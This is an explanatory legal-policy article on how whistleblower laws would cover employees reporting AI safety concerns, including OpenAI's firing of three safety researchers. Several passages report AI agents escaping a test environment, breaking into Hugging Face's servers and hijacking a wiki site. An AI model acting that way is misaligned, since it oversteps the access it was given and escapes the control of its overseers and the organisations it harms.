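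Only part of this decline is deliberate. The SEC's leaders think their predecessors chased large case counts, and they criticise waves of technical cases that identified no direct harm to investors, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *SEC FY 2025 Enforcement Results Reveal Changing Priorities* (2026). Enforcement also tends to slow when the leadership changes, and the SEC's workforce shrank by about 15 per cent, which limits how many cases it can investigate whatever its priorities.

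The SEC received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals in fiscal 2025, nearly 19 per cent more than the year before, though the total is a little misleading as a measure of whistleblowing. About 27,000 of these were whistleblower tips, the SEC told Congress, and two people sent some 12,000 of them, leaving around 15,000 from everyone else. The SEC has to divide its attention between those tips and a complaint about AI contracts. More than half of that year's tips alleged market manipulation or fraud in the sale of securities, which are much closer to what Atkins wants to pursue.

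The Foot Locker case is the best evidence that the rule has survived the change of leadership. The law firm Pillsbury found it notable that the SEC brought the case even though there was no apparent fraud or harm to investors and the company had cooperated. Foot Locker had started to phase out the waiver in March 2024, before SEC staff contacted it, but did not finish updating its templates until June. The SEC was not aware of anyone the waiver had kept from reporting, or of any attempt to enforce it.

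Foot Locker's agreements also resemble OpenAI's exit papers. Foot Locker's former employees could file charges with the SEC and take part in its investigations, but they gave up any resulting money in exchange for severance pay. OpenAI's published papers did the same, with vested equity at stake instead. If Foot Locker broke the rule, OpenAI seems to have broken it too. The most obvious difference is that Foot Locker's shares traded on the New York Stock Exchange when it used the waiver, but the Monolith case suggests that this doesn't matter.

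Still, the Foot Locker order was milder than what Kohn wanted for OpenAI. Foot Locker had to pay the fine and stop violating the rule, but it did not have to contact the people who had signed, as KBR agreed to do. A settlement may also be a weaker public signal than it used to be, because on 18 May 2026, four days before the Foot Locker order, the SEC dropped its traditional policy of barring companies that settle from publicly denying its findings. If OpenAI settled on similar terms today, it could pay a modest fine, tell its former employees nothing, and keep saying that its agreements had been lawful.

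## Can the SEC serve as a channel for AI safety concerns?

The SEC can act on a safety concern only if the company also broke securities law, usually by deceiving investors. If the company was open about a danger, or never discussed it with investors, the SEC can do little, however serious the danger is.

Kohn's case rests on two separate claims. The first is that OpenAI's staff must be free to talk to the SEC, a freedom Rule 21F-17(a) already protects at both private and public companies. The second is that the SEC can do something useful about an unsafe AI system. Kohn argued in his statement that without information from whistleblowers, the government's ability to police AI would be "handicapped, risking catastrophic disaster". That supports the first claim much better than the second, because employees could be free to contact the SEC even if it had no power to help.

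Kohn nevertheless considers an anonymous complaint to the SEC or the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) the safest way to report concerns about AI safety, according to Whistleblower Network News. The CFTC, which oversees futures and other derivatives markets, has a whistleblower programme similar to the SEC's. Both agencies offer anonymity and possible awards, and their investigators can demand documents. But Congress has made neither agency responsible for AI safety, and President Trump has revoked the 2023 executive order that Kohn used to link AI safety to the agencies' work.

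### An example: the GPT-4o tests

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed the safety tests of GPT-4o, which it launched that May, into one week. OpenAI denied cutting corners. Suppose an employee believed the tests had been too rushed to catch dangerous behaviour and wanted to report this to the SEC.

An employee who believed OpenAI had rushed a model's safety testing would first need evidence that the company had misled investors. No law in 2024 specified how long OpenAI had to test a model, so a rushed test was not a violation in itself. But securities law forbids a company to mislead investors about material facts when it sells them securities, and OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors in October 2024. If OpenAI had assured them that every model went through the full testing described in its safety policies, and the employee could show that GPT-4o had not,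 she would have the start of a case. A vague assurance that OpenAI took safety seriously would not be enough, because courts usually treat such statements as sales talk.

The SEC has investigated a broadly similar complaint. According to Investment Executive, the investigation began after an employee said a company was misleading investors about its compliance with certain policies.

The false statement would also have to be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. OpenAI could argue that its investors cared about growth and would have invested anyway. The employee could reply that a serious failure would bring lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. In 2024 OpenAI would probably have had the stronger argument, unless the tests had skipped a specific danger or found one.

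An employee making the same argument now could point to more events that almost certainly matter to investors. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by early October the Federal Trade Commission was investigating safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic, and California's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI.

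If OpenAI fired an employee for reporting a concern, her protection would depend on whom she had told. The Dodd-Frank Act bans retaliation against whistleblowers, but in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) the Supreme Court held that this ban covers only people who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at a property company, had complained to senior management about suspected securities violations. The company fired him before he had told the SEC anything, so the Act did not protect him. Nor would it protect an OpenAI employee who went to her manager first, lost her job and then contacted the SEC.

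She would not have to prove that OpenAI had committed fraud. She would only need to reasonably believe that a securities violation may have occurred and tell the SEC so in writing. But if she reported anonymously and OpenAI did not know that she had reported, she would struggle to show that it fired her for doing so.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report suspected fraud inside the company, such as to a manager. But it mainly covers companies whose securities are publicly registered, and OpenAI is still private. The Center for AI Policy's *OpenAI Employees File Complaint Alleging Violations of SEC Regulations* (2024) argued that neither Sarbanes-Oxley nor Dodd-Frank can protect employees of private AI companies. That is broadly right about Sarbanes-Oxley but too strong about Dodd-Frank, which forbids retaliation by any "employer".

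California's general whistleblower statute fills part of the gap by protecting employees who report lawbreaking to the government or within the company. It could protect the employee if she told her manager that OpenAI was misleading investors, but probably not if she said only that the model was dangerous.

### When nobody was deceived

A company can act recklessly without breaking securities law if it is honest with investors about what it is doing. Suppose OpenAI had fully disclosed to its investors that it tested GPT-4o for a week, might have missed dangerous behaviour, and launched anyway to keep up with its competitors. The public would face the same danger, but the SEC would have no case.

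Bullock and Arnold describe a scenario in which an internal test shows that a new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, releases the model, and publicly misrepresents the test results. Bullock and Arnold consider it highly uncertain whether any of this is illegal, and they doubt that an employee who reported it to the government would have legal recourse if the company fired them.

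The misrepresentation is the only part of the scenario that might interest the SEC. If the company had said nothing about the test results, the SEC would have much weaker grounds to act, because silence alone is not usually securities fraud.

Even a successful case might leave the danger in place, because the company could correct its statements and keep selling the model. The SEC can fine a company and stop it from misleading investors, but it has no general power to order new safety tests or take a model off the market. Better disclosure would still have some value, since customers, lawmakers and other regulators would learn about the problem. But it is an indirect way to deal with a model that someone thinks could kill people. The SEC's current leaders also prefer cases with clear harm to investors.

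### Frances Haugen's complaints about Facebook

Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, tried this strategy in 2021. Her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the SEC, arguing that Facebook had misled investors because its public statements contradicted its own research. The complaints included Instagram's effects on teenagers and the spread of hate speech, which, like AI safety, are not securities matters in themselves. Haugen also gave internal documents to The Wall Street Journal and Congress. Facebook stood by its disclosures.

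More than five years later, no SEC enforcement action over her complaints has come to light. As with OpenAI, that doesn't mean the SEC ignored her, but the usual five-year limit on civil penalties has passed for most of what she described. Her documents clearly had more effect elsewhere. They led to Senate hearings, and in October 2023 dozens of states sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, over harm to young users.

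The legal theory behind Haugen's complaint was sound. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it described the misuse of user data as a hypothetical risk when it knew that misuse had already happened. That case was easier to prove than Haugen's because it concerned a specific event the company knew about. Complaints about AI companies are likely to follow the same pattern, so a concealed security incident would make a much stronger SEC case than a disagreement over whether a week of testing was enough.

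OpenAI's agents recently hijacked a German wiki site, and the company reportedly knew for months before independent researchers revealed it, Nolan writes. If a company in that position raised money while telling investors that losing control of its agents was only a possibility, an employee could report that to the SEC. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this.

### Telling the press first

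Haugen used the press and the SEC together. A 17 April 2026 ruling by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, shows that which one a whistleblower goes to first can matter a great deal if they hope for an award.

The whistleblower, known only as John Doe, told journalists about misconduct at a large company. The news reports led the SEC to open an investigation and contact him, and he cooperated. He did not file the SEC's tip form until more than eleven months after the agency first contacted him. His information helped the SEC win its case, but the agency refused him an award because the law requires whistleblowers to come forward "voluntarily" and it had approached him first. Two other whistleblowers in the same matter received $12 million, according to Courthouse News' *DC Circuit probes whistleblower bid for SEC award* (2025).

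Kohn argued Doe's appeal and mostly lost. Judge Rogers (2026), in *John Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, upheld the SEC's reading of "voluntarily". She noted that Doe could have told the SEC first, or told it and the press at the same time, without losing his claim. Telling Congress or another federal authority before the SEC made contact would also have counted as voluntary. But the court found that the SEC had used a footnote to brush aside Doe's request for an exemption, and ordered it to reconsider the request. In August Doe asked the Supreme Court for more time to appeal (*Exhibits to Doe Application for Extension to File Cert*, 2026).

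Schepis (2025) argues that denying awards to people who go to the media first undermines the goals of Dodd-Frank. It seems harsh to pay nothing to the person whose disclosure started the case. The SEC answers that the programme exists to bring information to the government early. Its rule is easy to follow for anyone who knows about it, but many people won't know. Doe said that only his later lawyer mentioned an award to him.

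The SEC may also be getting stricter. The National Whistleblower Center's *The Importance of NWC’s Amicus Brief in Doe v. SEC* criticises a separate decision, now before another appeals court, in which the agency gave an award for a tip that prompted an investigation but not for the same information submitted after press coverage had prompted one.

Reporting only to the company is risky too. In a case that reached the D.C. Circuit (2026) in May, the SEC had refused an award to a woman who said her internal complaint had led to a successful enforcement action. The SEC's rules required her to give it the information within 120 days of that complaint, and she had not. An OpenAI employee who wants both protection and a possible award should therefore file with the SEC first.

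### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI's rival Anthropic announced a confidential IPO filing a week before OpenAI did, according to Law360's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic In Confidentially Filing IPO Plans*. Anthropic has since listed. OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (1 December 2026).

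A listing would benefit OpenAI's staff most directly by bringing them under Sarbanes-Oxley. An employee who told her manager that the company was deceiving shareholders would then have federal protection, even if she had never contacted the SEC. Anthropic's employees should already have this protection.

A listing would also give whistleblowers more official statements to check. A public company has to publish a prospectus and then regular reports, and it can be liable for material falsehoods in them. An engineer who knows what happened in a safety test could compare it with what the company told shareholders. But lawyers fill prospectuses with warnings about what might go wrong, and a company that has warned investors of catastrophic accidents is harder to accuse of hiding the danger, unless, like Facebook in 2019, it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility.

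Even if OpenAI went public, the SEC would not become a safety regulator. The Center for AI Policy pointed out that even employees of public companies have to link their safety concerns to securities violations before these whistleblower laws protect them.

### Laws written for AI

Two measures deal with AI dangers directly: California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Grassley introduced in May 2025. The table compares them with the older laws.

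| Law | What the employee must reasonably believe | Whom the employee can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank Act | The company may have violated securities law | The SEC |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | A public company committed fraud or broke SEC rules | A supervisor, a federal agency or Congress |
| California's general whistleblower law | The company broke the law | The government, or someone with authority inside the company |
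| SB 53 | The company's activities pose a catastrophic risk, or it violated SB 53 | California's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone with authority inside the company |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | AI poses a "substantial and specific danger", or the company broke the law | The government, or someone inside the company |

The bill's standard is broader than that of SB 53, which sets its catastrophic threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) note in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that federal employees have had protection similar to the bill's for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak up.

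But Bullock and Arnold expect that the bill's "substantial and specific" standard would not protect reports of highly speculative future harms. An employee who said only that the GPT-4o tests felt rushed might not meet it. She would have a stronger case if she could say that the tests had missed a particular dangerous ability and explain how someone could use it.

SB 53 might suit her better than its catastrophic-risk threshold suggests. It also protects reports that a company has violated the act, though Sayidali and colleagues describe it as protecting safety disclosures only about catastrophic risks. The act forbids large AI developers from making materially false statements about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. If OpenAI rushed a test today and falsely claimed to have followed its framework, an employee who works on catastrophic risks could report that to California's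 attorney general. She would not need to show that any investor had been misled, so SB 53 is already a better fit than the SEC for this kind of concern.

The federal bill would extend protection nationwide and make contractual waivers of its rights unenforceable, which would directly address the kind of exit agreements that started the OpenAI dispute. The bill has supporters in both parties but has not passed.

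In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed a nearly identical text that also covered contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so it often carries measures that would stall on their own. But in July Senate Democrats blocked it over the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). In mid-November Tiahrt was still urging Congress to pass the bill without extra provisions on AI chips (*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, 2026).

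There is no public sign that either chamber has adopted the whistleblower amendment. If Congress does not pass Grassley's bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and he will have to introduce it again.

### Which law would cover the researchers OpenAI fired?

OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in autumn 2026 is a hard test case for all of these laws.

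OpenAI called the three fired safety researchers' alleged mishandling of information a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Constantin writes that the company reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety group Redwood Research. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company has good reason to keep secret.

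The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. Korbak said the company told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni said he had removed sensitive details from the material he shared. According to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece co-written by Koch (2026), Wang said she had opened an executive's email by accident because of an IT error and had reported it within minutes.

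Securities law offers the three little help. None of them is known to have gone to the SEC, so Dodd-Frank probably does not apply, and they cannot bring an ordinary Sarbanes-Oxley claim because OpenAI is a private company.

California's laws don't protect disclosures to outside safety groups. Nolan quotes Bullock as saying he knew of no law that did and thought there probably shouldn't be one. Bullock and Arnold had earlier warned that overly broad protection could let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act doesn't protect disclosures to outside safety groups either, so even if Congress had passed it, it would not have protected the sharing that OpenAI alleges.

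The researchers might have a claim under SB 53 or California's general law, but only if they are right about why they lost their jobs and had reported a catastrophic risk or a legal violation inside the company. Arguing for better safety practices may not count. Korbak's position is particularly unclear because speaking to METR, an evaluator the company invited in, looks more like internal reporting than leaking, but METR is neither a government agency nor part of OpenAI's management.

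That gap matters more as AI companies rely on outside evaluators. Koch and his co-authors write that days before the firings, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord committing companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Employees who deal with those evaluators need to know what they can safely say. A narrow rule protecting disclosures of safety information to approved evaluators would help, and would not have to cover leaks to competitors or the press.

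In their October letter to Altman, House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked what they had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason to fire them. Constantin reports that the lawmakers also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and wanted answers by 13 November. They asked Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information, which would protect more people than any of the laws above.
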